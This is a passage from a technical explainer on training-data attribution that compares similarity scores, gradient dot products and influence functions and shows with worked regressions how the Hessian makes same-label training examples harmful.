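Myrtakis and colleagues call this problem "influence fading", because an example that mattered during training can look unimportant at the end. The effect can be extreme when a network is very confident. In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the loss was so flat that the computed influence of every training image was exactly zero for more than 30% of the test images. For those test images, the training images cannot be ranked by influence. They can still be ranked by similarity, though that ranking may not be meaningful.

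Similarity can also be better than gradient scores at finding examples that a network fits well. In a test in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026), similarity was far better at finding planted images that taught a network to respond to a hidden trigger.

### Adding the missing signals to similarity

These comparisons test similarity against methods that differ from it in several ways at once. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of each missing signal by adding the signals back to the similarity score. Adding only the training signal gives the score used in representer point selection.

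The 5,000 science questions for the language model Qwen3-8B came with worked explanations. 500 questions had a wrong answer, and another 500 had an explanation copied from a different question. The table gives the AUPRC for finding each kind of error. For CIFAR-10, it shows the best version of a signal where Li and colleagues tried several. For Qwen3-8B, it shows results from the layer where combining both signals worked best.

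| Score | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Wrong answers, Qwen3-8B | Wrong explanations, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a random order | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Similarity alone | 0.218 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| With the training signal | 0.337 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| With the behaviour signal | 0.224 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| With both signals | 0.337 | 0.984 | 0.509 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the training signal raised the share of wrong labels in the top 1% of the list from 29% to 62%, and in the top 10% from 22% to 43%. Adding the behaviour signal made little difference, with or without the training signal. This makes sense if the behaviour is the logit of the correct class. The derivative of a logit with respect to itself is always 1, so the behaviour signal has the same size for every trusted image, however well the network classifies it.

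The language model's results look stranger, since either signal alone pushed the score well below chance. With 500 wrong answers among 5,000 questions, the lowest possible AUPRC is 0.052, which occurs when all 500 are at the bottom of the list. Each signal alone therefore separated the wrong answers from the other questions very well but ranked them last, while using both signals moved them to the top. Reversing the list would also have worked, but someone who did not already know where the errors were would have had no reason to do so. A plausible reading is that one signal is enough to identify examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, but both are needed to tell whether that influence is towards or away from the behaviour in question.

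The choice of layer also mattered. With activations from the model's last layer, the score for wrong answers reached at most 0.466 with either signal alone and 0.557 with both. The three earlier layers that Li and colleagues tried all gave at least 0.976 with both signals. Wrong explanations were harder to find at every layer. The best scores in all three searches therefore required the training signal, but at most of the language model's layers it was useful only when combined with the behaviour signal.

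### When a few examples dominate every ranking

A drawback of weighting by training loss is that an example with a very high loss has a large gradient, so it can strongly influence many test examples that have little in common with it. In a two-dimensional illustration by Barshan and colleagues, a single outlier was the most influential training example for a large region of possible test inputs. Outside that region, the most influential example was always one of just five others, all with high losses.

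The same concentration appeared in a logistic regression trained on MNIST. Lists of the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images could have contained 50,000 different images, but they contained only 4,984. On average, the model gave the labels of these images a probability of 0.27, and the labels of the images at the top of each list only 0.17. The model thus misclassified most of the "helpful" images.

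Retraining confirmed that this is a real property of the model. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues deleted the most helpful training image according to the influence function and fitted the model again. The test loss rose by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0048 after deleting the test image's nearest neighbour. Both figures are quite uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.0024, but the difference in how far the parameters moved was much clearer. Deleting the high-loss image moved them by 0.039, about 13 times as far as the 0.003 from deleting the nearest neighbour, and only part of that movement affected the loss on the test image.

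Koh and Liang exploited the same concentration in an attack on a classifier of dogs and fish. One of its 1,800 training images showed both a dog and a fish. The model gave that image's label a probability of 77%, the lowest in the training set, and the next lowest was 90%. They changed this one image too slightly for a person to notice and retrained the top layer, which made the model misclassify 16 of 30 test photographs of a particular dog.

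Whether the concentration is a problem depends on what the list is for. Someone cleaning a dataset wants to see the examples that affect many predictions. Barshan and colleagues argue that a user who asks about one prediction learns little from an odd, misclassified image that also tops the list for many other inputs. Their alternative, relative influence, divides the influence by the square root of the example's self-influence. In two-class logistic regression, this cancels the training-loss factor, which Tailor and colleagues give as the reason relative influence selects fewer outliers and mislabelled examples.

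High-loss test examples can distort a ranking as well. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, searched for wrong labels in text datasets by averaging each training example's gradient similarity to a set of clean reference examples. A few reference examples with very large gradients dominated the averages and added noise. The cosine between gradients removes this noise because it divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. But it also discards the length of the training gradient, which tends to be larger for mislabelled examples. When scores were averaged class by class on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the cosine was less accurate than the other scores once 15% or more of the data was checked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing only by the length of the reference gradient, which would stop a few reference examples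 from dominating while keeping the training loss in the score.

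## What is lost when the Hessian is left out

The gradient dot product includes the labels and the training loss, so it supplies most of what the input dot product lacks. It still differs from the influence function by the factor H⁻¹. Without this factor, it gives every direction in parameter space equal weight, even though the training data constrain some directions tightly and others hardly at all.

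### Resistance from the other training examples

At the fitted parameters θ̂, the average loss is at its minimum, so moving the parameters by a small amount d raises it by about ½dᵀHd. Removing z subtracts L(z, θ)/n from the average. To first order, the objective then changes by

½dᵀHd − (1/n) ∇L(z) · d.

The first term increases with any movement, while the second decreases with movement along the gradient of z. Their sum is smallest at d = (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z), which is the parameter change that the influence function predicts. Similarly, a weight hanging from a spring stretches it by a distance equal to the force divided by the stiffness. The gradient of z corresponds to the force, and H to the stiffness.

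Koh and Liang call this stiffness the "resistance" of the other training points. It is weakest in directions where the training inputs vary little.

The eigenvectors of H make this precise. An eigenvector is a direction vⱼ that H only stretches, so that Hvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ. The eigenvalue λⱼ measures how sharply the average loss curves upward in that direction. H has one such direction for each parameter, all at right angles to each other, and H⁻¹ multiplies movement along vⱼ by 1/λⱼ. Therefore

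∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) = Σⱼ (1/λⱼ) (vⱼ · ∇L(z_test)) (vⱼ · ∇L(z)).

The gradient dot product is the same sum without the factors 1/λⱼ. In the earlier table, the eigenvectors were the coordinate axes, and the multipliers 2 and 4 changed example B's product of inputs from 1 + 2 to 2 + 8.

Training inputs can vary little along a direction even if every feature varies a lot. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for example, usually have similar values. Suppose two such pixels in a least-squares model each have a mean square of 1 over the training images, and their product averages 0.9. H then has an eigenvalue of 1.9 for raising both pixels' parameters together and 0.1 for raising one while lowering the other. The same push moves the parameters 19 times as far in the second direction, because few training images show a difference between the two pixels.

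### A feature in 100 examples and a feature in 2

Suppose a workshop predicts repair bills with a linear model, fitted by least squares, that has one parameter for each part. The training set has 100 bills for part A alone, 50 for €9 and 50 for €11, and two bills for part B alone, for €4 and €6. The fitted parameters are the averages, €10 and €5. The model predicts €15 for a test job that needs both parts.

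An €11 bill for part A and a €6 bill for part B are both €1 above the model's prediction, so their residuals are equal. Their inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test input is (1, 1), so each has a dot product of 1 with the test input. Because both the residuals and the input dot products are equal, the gradient dot products are too.

The Hessian of the squared loss ½(θᵀx − y)² is the average of xxᵀ, which here is a diagonal matrix with entries 100/102 and 2/102. Its inverse multiplies the A bill's product by 1.02 and the B bill's by 51, so the B bill has 50 times the influence. The influence function predicts that removing the A bill would lower the test prediction by €0.01, and removing the B bill by €0.50. The B bill has more influence because only two bills determine the estimated price of part B, while 100 bills determine that of part A.

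The gap is even wider when the model is refitted. Without the €11 bill, the average for part A falls to about €9.99. Without the €6 bill, only the €4 bill is left, so the prediction falls by €1. The exact ratio of the two effects is therefore 99, while the influence function gives 50. The influence function underestimates the B bill's effect by half because H includes the resistance of every training example, even the one to be removed, and removing the B bill halves the resistance in its direction. Cook's correction for linear regression accounts for this by dividing by 1 − v, where v is 1/2 for the B bill and 1/100 for the A bill.

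Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same kind of correction to logistic regression, where it is no longer exact. They multiply each influence by 1/(1 − h), where

h = (1/n) σ(θᵀx) σ(−θᵀx) xᵀH⁻¹x

is the example's own share of the resistance in its direction. They removed sets of up to 5% of the training examples from five image, text and audio datasets and refitted the model. The plain influence function usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version stayed close to it. The two versions agree when examples far outnumber parameters or when the penalty on large parameters is strong. They separate when a few examples supply most of the resistance in some direction, which is also where leaving out the Hessian costs most.

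Koh and Liang's readmission model had a rare feature, being a child. Only four training patients were children, so the data barely constrained the parameter for this feature. If the model codes the feature as 0 or 1, sharing it adds 1 to a dot product, the same as sharing any common yes-or-no feature. Inspecting the fitted parameters did not reveal the problem either, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients. But a calculation based on the influence function showed that the child feature contributed much of the four children's influence.

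Weakly constrained directions also make a model easier to attack. Koh and Liang attacked the dog-and-fish classifier one test image at a time, trying to reverse each of 591 correct predictions. They succeeded for 57% by changing one training image, for 77% by changing two, and for all but one test image by changing ten. They observe that the attack moves a training image in a direction of low variance, and they expect it to become harder as the training set grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins list 2,048 features per image for this dataset. With only 1,800 training images, only the penalty constrains at least 248 directions in the parameters.

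### Confidently classified examples resist little

In least squares, every example with the same input adds the same amount to the Hessian H. In logistic regression, the weight σ(θᵀx)σ(−θᵀx) on each example's contribution falls as the model becomes more confident, from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to about 0.045 at 3 and about 0.0066 at 5.

The number of examples containing a feature is not enough to judge how firmly the data fix its parameter. The logistic loss is nearly flat for a confidently classified example, so that example has little weight in the Hessian. If the feature appears in 100 examples with margins of 5, their weights add up to about 0.66. Three examples with margins of 0 have a total weight of 0.75, so they constrain the parameter more than the hundred do.

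An example's weight in the Hessian is the same at margins of 5 and −5, because the loss is also nearly straight at large negative margins. A mislabelled example whose label the model confidently contradicts therefore has almost the largest possible gradient, but adds almost no curvature to limit how far other examples move the parameters.

In Koh and Liang's experiment with a linear support vector machine, the Hessian contains no information about the data. They trained the model on the same MNIST 1s and 7s, with the penalty 0.005‖θ‖². The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and they set it to zero. Only the penalty contributes to H, so H is 0.01 times the identity matrix and the influence function is exactly 100 times the gradient dot product.

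For the 100 training images with the most influence on a misclassified test image, an SVM influence score that took the loss's second derivative as zero considerably overestimated the change in loss after retraining. At an SVM's minimum, many examples sit at the kink in the loss, where their loss starts to rise as soon as the parameters move in the wrong direction. A second derivative of zero does not capture that rise. When Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a smooth curve that followed it very closely, and kept the same fitted parameters, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95. Smoothing also changes the gradients of examples near the kink, so the improvement does not come from the Hessian alone.

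### The gradient dot product as the first term of a series

The Hessian's role also becomes visible if one follows the refit step by step. Suppose training has reached θ̂, and someone then gives z a little extra weight ε and continues with gradient descent at step size η. Let d be the distance moved from θ̂. Near the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is about Hd, so each step replaces d with

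d − η(Hd + ε∇L(z)).

At the start d is zero, and the first step moves the parameters by −εη∇L(z). The other examples play no part in it, because at θ̂ the gradient of the average loss is zero. Taking the dot product of this movement with the test gradient gives the gradient dot product, apart from the common factor −εη. After the first step, Hd is no longer zero, and every later step combines the same push from z with a pull back towards the old minimum. After K steps the total movement is

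−ε · η Σᵢ (I − ηH)ⁱ ∇L(z), with i running from 0 to K − 1.

The gradient dot product uses only the term i = 0. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ, the sum is a geometric series, and it multiplies the push by

(1 − (1 − ηλⱼ)ᴷ)/λⱼ.

If the step size is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the power shrinks to zero as K grows, which leaves 1/λⱼ. The series therefore converges to H⁻¹. The table shows the multipliers for η = 1 and eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.01.

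| Gradient steps | Eigenvalue 0.5 | Eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 99.3 |
| At convergence | 2 | 100 |

After one step, the movement in the two directions looks similar. In the firmly constrained direction, the pull from the other examples balances the push from z within about ten steps. In the weakly constrained direction, the parameters keep drifting for hundreds of steps and move 50 times as far. A similarity score, even one weighted by the training loss, omits all the corrections that the other examples make after the first step.

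Koh and Liang used this series to compute influence because inverting H directly takes too much computation for models with many parameters. They started from the test gradient and repeatedly applied the recursion, replacing H at each step with the second derivatives of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. With zero steps, this procedure gives the gradient dot product. For their ten-class MNIST model, averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps accurately predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

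The derivation above starts at the minimum, whereas real training starts elsewhere and uses random batches of examples. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) tracked how the parameters respond to the weight of z throughout such a run. At each step, the batch's second derivatives shrink the accumulated response, and z's current gradient adds to it if z is in the batch. They proved that for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, this response converges to the influence function's H⁻¹∇L(z). The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, along with some regularity conditions. In these models, then, the order of the training examples stops mattering if training runs long enough.

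### Early stopping and damping

If training does not run long enough, H⁻¹ overstates the response in weakly constrained directions. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximate the multiplier after K steps as

(1 − exp(−ηKλⱼ))/λⱼ.

This is close to 1/λⱼ when the eigenvalue is large and close to ηK when it is small. Bae and colleagues point out that it behaves much like 1/(λⱼ + δ) with δ = 1/(ηK), the multiplier one gets by adding δ to every eigenvalue of H. People usually add such a constant, a practice called damping, to make H safe to invert.

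For a model trained for only 100 steps, the damped version can be the better answer. Removing z and retraining for 100 steps would scale the parameter change in the table's weakly constrained direction by about 63, not 100. For a fully trained model, the same damping is an error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows that cutting the series short when computing influence has the same effect as extra damping, even if the user adds none.

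As the damping δ grows, the influence function approaches the gradient dot product, up to a constant factor. With eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.01, a damping of 0.01 gives multipliers of 1.96 and 50, which preserves much of the difference between the directions. A damping of 1 gives 0.67 and 0.99. When δ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all multipliers are close to 1/δ, and the ranking is that of the gradient dot product. Two analyses that both report "influence functions" can therefore use very different amounts of information from the Hessian, depending on the damping.

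Wang and colleagues tested whether the weakly constrained, low-curvature directions matter in practice, using small neural networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They computed influence using only directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. They then compared the predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. Dropping the low-curvature directions made the predictions clearly less accurate. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Better Hessians Matter* that closer approximations to the Hessian gave better influence scores in small networks.

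### One step compared with a refit on FashionMNIST

Li and colleagues ranked the training images for their logistic regression on FashionMNIST both by the effect of a single gradient step, with η = 0.1, and by the inverse Hessian. Both rankings use the same test loss and the same training loss, so they differ only in how the parameters respond. They trained the model on 20,000 images, with a small penalty that guarantees a single minimum, until the gradient was practically zero, so incomplete training cannot explain any disagreement between the rankings.

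Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of training images that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. The value of 0.043 therefore means that these two rankings agreed on only about 52% of pairs. Li and colleagues also measured sign agreement, the share of training images rated helpful by both methods or harmful by both. It was 0.517, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar figures.

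Taking more steps helps only if there are many of them. The rankings after one step and after five were nearly the same (τ = 0.957). The inputs were scaled to length 1, so no eigenvalue of the logistic loss's Hessian can exceed 0.5. At η = 0.1, five steps would therefore reduce the multiplier in the steepest direction by at most about 10% relative to the flattest.

The inverse Hessian in this comparison had a damping of 0.01. The model has 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten classes. For inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues of the logistic loss's Hessian add up to at most 0.9, so their average is at most about 0.0001, and no more than 90 of them can be above 0.01. In most directions, the damping is therefore larger than the curvature, and the inverse Hessian multiplies the contribution by close to 100. The two rankings must differ mainly because the inverse Hessian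 shrinks the contribution of a relatively small number of high-curvature directions. These probably include the broad patterns of light and dark that many clothing images share, which add a lot to a dot product but carry little information about any one image.

In a separate comparison without damping, Li and colleagues tested how well reweighting an example approximates removing it. They gave each training image an extra weight of 0.00001, found the new minimum, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from exact leave-one-out retraining. The τ was 0.980, and the two top-5% lists shared 94% of their images. With an extra weight of 0.1, τ fell to 0.771 and the overlap to 59%. The influence function describes the limit of very small weights, so these results support using it to rank examples by their leave-one-out effect in this model.

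Even with the tiny weight, the signs agreed for only 78% of the images. The same offset in every image's influence could cause this, since it would keep their order but move small influences across zero. The penalty could produce such an offset if the loss after a removal is averaged over the remaining n − 1 examples, because the penalty then becomes slightly weaker relative to each of them, whichever example is missing.

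Li and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between one gradient step and leave-one-out retraining. They computed the near-zero τ with a damped inverse Hessian, and the undamped one could rank the images somewhat differently. But more damping generally brings the ranking closer to that of the gradient dot product, so damping is unlikely to have caused the disagreement. Both rankings include the labels and the training loss, so these can't explain why so many images changed sign. In two-class logistic regression, too, only H⁻¹ can make the influence function and the gradient dot product differ in sign. This is how a training example can harm the prediction for a similar test example with the same label.

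## Training examples with the same label that harm the prediction

Koh and Liang compared the influence function with simplified versions of itself on MNIST 1s and 7s. For a test image of a 7, they found many training 7s that harmed the prediction.

### Three plots of 1s and 7s

Three scatter plots compare each training image's full influence on the test image with a simplified score that leaves out one or two factors of the formula. Green dots are training 7s, and red dots are training 1s. A dot's height is the full influence, and its horizontal position is the simplified score. If the missing factors made no difference, every dot would lie on the diagonal.

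The first plot leaves out the training-loss factor. This exaggerates the influence of many images but never changes its sign, because the missing factor is always positive.

The second plot shows the score computed with the training loss but without H⁻¹. Under this simplified score, every 7 counts as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but under the full formula many of the 7s are harmful.

The third plot leaves out both factors, which reduces the formula to

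y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · x_testᵀx.

For a single test image, this score is proportional to the label-signed dot product. The dots lie quite far from the diagonal because the score has both the wrong sizes seen in the first plot and the wrong signs seen in the second.

Koh and Liang report similar trends for other test images. They don't give a count of the harmful 7s or a correlation for any of the plots, so the experiment shows that such images are not rare, but not what share of the 7s they make up.

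Koh and Liang show one of these harmful training images next to the test image. Both are 7s, but training on the harmful image makes the model less confident that the test image is a 7. They explain that the two images "look very different" to the model. In the formula, this means that x_testᵀH⁻¹x is negative for the pair, which the images' dot product does not show.

### Why the labels decide every sign without the Hessian

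A pixel value is zero where the image is blank and positive where there is ink. The dot product of two images adds up products of such values, so it is never negative:

x · x_test ≥ 0.

Without H⁻¹, the influence of z on the test loss has the sign of −y_test y (x_test · x), because the σ factors are positive. Pixel values are never negative, so x_test · x can't be negative either. Extra weight on z therefore can't raise the test loss if the labels agree, or lower it if they differ. This means no 7 can be harmful to a test 7 and no 1 can be helpful, whatever the images look like and whatever the model has learned, so the second plot had to show this pattern. The same holds for any other inputs without negative values, such as word counts in emails or yes-or-no features in patient records.

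*On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (2023) proves that, for a linear two-class classifier on features that are never negative, same-label examples are helpful and other-label examples harmful even with H⁻¹ included, provided H⁻¹ has no negative entries apart from negligible ones. The paper leaves testing this condition on data to future work.

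A short argument shows that the condition almost never holds exactly. H is a weighted average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, so it has no negative entries when the features have none. Suppose that H⁻¹ has none either. The product HH⁻¹ is the identity matrix, so for any two different features i and k,

Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (H⁻¹)ⱼₖ = 0.

A sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if every term is zero. One of the terms is Hᵢᵢ(H⁻¹)ᵢₖ, and Hᵢᵢ is positive, so (H⁻¹)ᵢₖ must be zero. H⁻¹ is therefore diagonal, and so is H, which means that no two features are ever non-zero in the same training example. The classifier in the theorem also has a bias term, which acts as a feature equal to 1 in every example, so the condition fails if any other feature is ever non-zero. It may still hold approximately for features that are rarely non-zero together, but neighbouring pixels in an image of a digit very often are.

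Negative entries in H⁻¹ make negative values of x_testᵀH⁻¹x possible. One can also show that such values have to occur. Write cᵢ for x_testᵀH⁻¹xᵢ and wᵢ for the weight of example i in the Hessian. Multiplying H by H⁻¹x_test gives back x_test, which written out is

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ xᵢ = x_test.

At any pixel that is blank in the test image, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be too. Each training image with ink there contributes its cᵢ times a positive number, and the other images contribute nothing. Unless all these cᵢ are zero, some must be negative to cancel the positive ones. For a test 7, each image with a negative cᵢ is either a 7 that harms the prediction or a 1 that helps it. With a penalty on large parameters, the cancellation is only approximate, but it gets closer as the penalty gets smaller.

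In Koh and Liang's plot, many of the negative values belonged to 7s. This had to come from the data, because the argument above does not determine how the negative values divide between 7s and 1s.

### A regression small enough to refit by hand

The same reversal occurs in a model with two parameters. Take a least-squares model without an intercept, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set has eleven points, all with target 1: nine at (1, 1), one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

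10w₁ + 9w₂ = 10

9w₁ + 10w₂ = 10

The solution is w₁ = w₂ = 10/19, or about 0.526. For a test point at (2, 1) with target 2, the model predicts 1.579, which is too low.

Now add a training point at (1, 2), also with target 2. It looks as if it should help. It has the same target as the test point, the model's prediction for it is too low by the same amount, and its input has a dot product of 4 and a cosine of 0.8 with the test input. The equations become

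11w₁ + 11w₂ = 12

11w₁ + 14w₂ = 14

Subtracting the first from the second gives w₂ = 2/3, and then w₁ = 14/33, or about 0.424. The test prediction falls to 1.515, further from 2, so this exact calculation shows that the new point is harmful.

This happens because the nine points at (1, 1) all have target 1, which keeps the sum w₁ + w₂ close to 1. Fitting the new point requires a higher w₁ + 2w₂. Since the sum can hardly rise, the loss is lowest when w₂ rises and w₁ falls. The test prediction is 2w₁ + w₂, which is the sum plus w₁. The sum rises by 0.038, but w₁ falls by 0.102, so the prediction falls by 0.064.

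A single training step would have given the opposite answer. Suppose gradient descent continues from the old weights with the new point included, using a step size of 0.04 on half the sum of squared errors. Only the new point affects the first step, so both weights rise, and the test prediction improves from 1.579 to 1.646. But the sum of the weights is now 1.10, and the nine common points start to reduce it. Over later steps, w₂ keeps rising while w₁ falls. The test prediction drops below its original value at the fifteenth step and settles at 1.515. The gradient dot product correctly describes the first step, which moves the test prediction in the opposite direction from its final change.

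For least squares, Cook's exact correction also gives the sign. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, write the change in the test prediction from deleting example i as

x_testᵀN⁻¹xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

Here N is the sum of all the matrices xxᵀ, rᵢ is the prediction for example i minus its target, and hᵢᵢ = xᵢᵀN⁻¹xᵢ is the example's leverage, the quantity v in Cook's correction. For the point at (1, 2), the numerator is (−0.152)(−0.242) = 0.037 and the leverage is 0.424, so the exact change is 0.037 / (1 − 0.424) = 0.064.

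The influence function leaves out the denominator, and Hu and colleagues prove that this can make it rank the wrong example as the most influential. But the denominator is positive whenever the model can still be fitted without the example, so leaving it out can't change the direction the prediction moves. The sign reversal in this regression therefore also occurs when the model is refitted, and is not an error of the influence function.

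Deleting examples one at a time can also understate this kind of harm. If we add a second copy of the point at (1, 2), the test prediction falls again, to 1.489. Deleting one copy then raises it by 0.026, while deleting both raises it by 0.090, about 3.5 times as much. Hu and colleagues prove that for c copies of an example with leverage h, this ratio is c(1 − h)/(1 − ch), which is always greater than c. If a training set contains many 7s in one unusual handwriting, their combined effect on a test 7 may therefore be much larger than the sum of their individual influences.

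### How strong the correlation has to be

The regression is a special case of a simple rule. Suppose that two features have the Hessian

H = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]],

where ρ measures how strongly they vary together. The eleven original points have ρ = 0.9, apart from a scale factor that does not affect signs. Inverting H gives, for the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2),

x_testᵀH⁻¹x = (4 − 5ρ)/(1 − ρ²).

When ρ is 0, this equals the plain dot product, 4. It falls to 0 at ρ = 0.8 and is negative for any larger ρ.

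Splitting each input into a part along (1, 1) and a part along (1, −1) shows where the threshold comes from. The test input is 1.5(1, 1) + 0.5(1, −1), and the training input is 1.5(1, 1) − 0.5(1, −1). The parts along (1, 1) point the same way and contribute 4.5 to the dot product, while the parts along (1, −1) point in opposite directions and contribute −0.5. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first contribution by 1 + ρ and the second by 1 − ρ.

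| ρ | Shared part | Difference | Corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | −0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | −5.00 | −2.63 |
| 0.95 | 2.31 | −10.00 | −7.69 |

Most of the dot product comes from what the training and test inputs share with nearly every other training example. Those other examples already determine how the model treats the shared part. The new example can change only how the model treats the difference between the features, and that change makes the prediction for the test point worse.

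The threshold of 0.8 equals the cosine between the two inputs. For any pair (a, b) and (b, a) with positive a and b, the sign reverses when ρ exceeds their cosine, 2ab/(a² + b²). More similar pairs need a stronger correlation, but a reversal is possible at any cosine below 1. It is impossible only when the training input is a positive multiple of the test input, because x_testᵀH⁻¹x_test is always positive.

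Damping can hide the reversal. Adding δ to the diagonal of H has the same effect on the sign as replacing ρ with ρ/(1 + δ). With ρ = 0.9, any damping above 0.125 makes the product positive again. If someone adds that much damping only when computing influence, the result has the wrong sign for the model they trained.

A penalty used in training, by contrast, changes the model, so it can change whether an example is harmful. Adding w₁² + w₂² to half the sum of squared errors in the regression above makes the new point helpful, and including that point then raises the test prediction from 1.429 to 1.448.

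In a linear model whose inputs are never negative, an analysis that approximates the Hessian H by its diagonal cannot find any harmful training examples with the test example's label. The inverse of a diagonal Hessian has no negative entries, so the labels alone determine the sign of each training example's influence, as they do without the Hessian.

### Does centring the inputs solve the problem?

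The sign proof assumes that inputs are never negative, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to subtract the average training image from every image before taking dot products. Pixels darker than average then become positive and lighter ones become negative. Two 7s can now have a negative dot product, so the label-signed score can rate one as harmful to the prediction for the other.

Centring allows the dot product to take either sign, but the sign can still be wrong, because centring removes the average of each feature and leaves the correlations between features unchanged. The formula (4 − 5ρ)/(1 − ρ²) does not require positive inputs, so it also applies when (2, 1) and (1, 2) are deviations from the average. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, the dot product of 4 still becomes −2.63. The opposite error is also possible. At the same correlation, the deviations (2, 1) and (1, −3)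 have a dot product of −1 but a corrected product of 18.4.

Adding a mirror image of each of the twelve training points, with the signs of both the input and the target reversed, centres the data at zero. The fitted weights stay the same because every term in the two equations doubles, so the test prediction is still 1.515. Deleting the original point at (1, 2) raises the prediction to 1.538, so that point is still harmful despite its dot product of 4 with the test input. If the model also has an intercept, deleting the point raises the prediction to 1.526.

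Centring the features also changes the dot products and can switch their signs. If the model has an intercept with no penalty, the intercept absorbs the shift, so the predictions and every leave-one-out effect stay the same. Rescaling a feature, for example from metres to centimetres, also changes the dot products without changing these effects if the model has no penalty. The product x_testᵀH⁻¹x does not depend on these arbitrary choices, since H changes along with the inputs.

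Making the dot product match x_testᵀH⁻¹x would also require removing the correlations, by multiplying every input by the inverse square root of H. But this still uses the Hessian, which in logistic regression depends on the fitted model.

### Harmful examples with correct labels

A training example can harm a prediction even when its label is correct. In the regression, every target, including those of the added point and the test point, is the larger of the two coordinates. A linear model can't reproduce this rule, so a better fit at (1, 2) makes the prediction at (2, 1) less accurate.

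The table shows how adding one point with a correct or incorrect target to the original eleven changes the test prediction.

| Added point | Target | Target correct? | Test prediction (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.579 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | Yes | 1.758 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | No | 1.333 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | Yes | 1.515 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | No | 1.667 |

The point at (2, 1) is mislabelled and, as one would expect, harms the test prediction. Correcting its target makes it helpful. The point at (1, 2) is harmful because its target is correct, and a wrong target would improve the test prediction. Someone who tried to repair the data by changing the targets of harmful examples would introduce an error at (1, 2).

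In the logistic formula, an ordinary 7 mislabelled as a 1 typically harms the prediction on a test 7 because the labels differ and x_testᵀH⁻¹x is positive. A correctly labelled 7 can harm that prediction only if x_testᵀH⁻¹x is negative.

The label and the sign of the influence don't always distinguish mislabelled training examples from correctly labelled ones that harm the prediction. A 1 mislabelled as a 7 has the same label as a test 7 and may well harm its prediction. One has to look at the image to tell it from a genuine 7 that is also harmful.

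Averaging influence over many test examples can help identify wrong labels, because a wrong label tends to harm more predictions than a correct one. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* tested this on images of 4s and 9s, after relabelling 20% of the training 9s as 4s. It averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified. A threshold on this average flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. Most correctly labelled images had a helpful average influence, though they may still have harmed the predictions for particular test images. The separation was much weaker for chest X-rays, where correctly labelled scans also had high harmful averages.

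*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) used self-influence instead to search for wrong labels among 1,000 MNIST images, 10% of which had flipped labels. When self-influence was computed with the influence function, a mislabelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one 87% of the time. Self-influence can't identify same-label examples that harm a prediction, because whether they are harmful depends on the test example.

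Yang and colleagues looked at a test image of a 4 that resembles a 9. The eight training images that their method ranked as most harmful were all 9s that resemble 4s. This is what most people would expect, but it is weak evidence that the ranking is right. When they trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, their method's predictions of the test loss had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the actual losses. The influence function did worse, at 0.10.

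Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, built a method of explaining predictions that treats the label and the sign of the influence as separate. It sorts influential training examples into four groups:

- Support: helpful, with the same label as the prediction.
- Support by contrast: helpful, with the other label.
- Oppose: harmful, with the other label.
- Oppose by contrast: harmful, with the same label.

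If the inputs of a linear model are never negative, a score without the Hessian leaves both "by contrast" groups empty. Nematov and colleagues show users the last group only when the prediction is wrong, so that users can look at every possible source of the mistake. For a correct prediction, they show the two supporting groups. They also require examples to be close to the test input, because otherwise mislabelled and ambiguous training examples tend to turn up as explanations for any prediction. They use similarity to filter the influential examples and the influence function to determine whether each one helps or harms the prediction.

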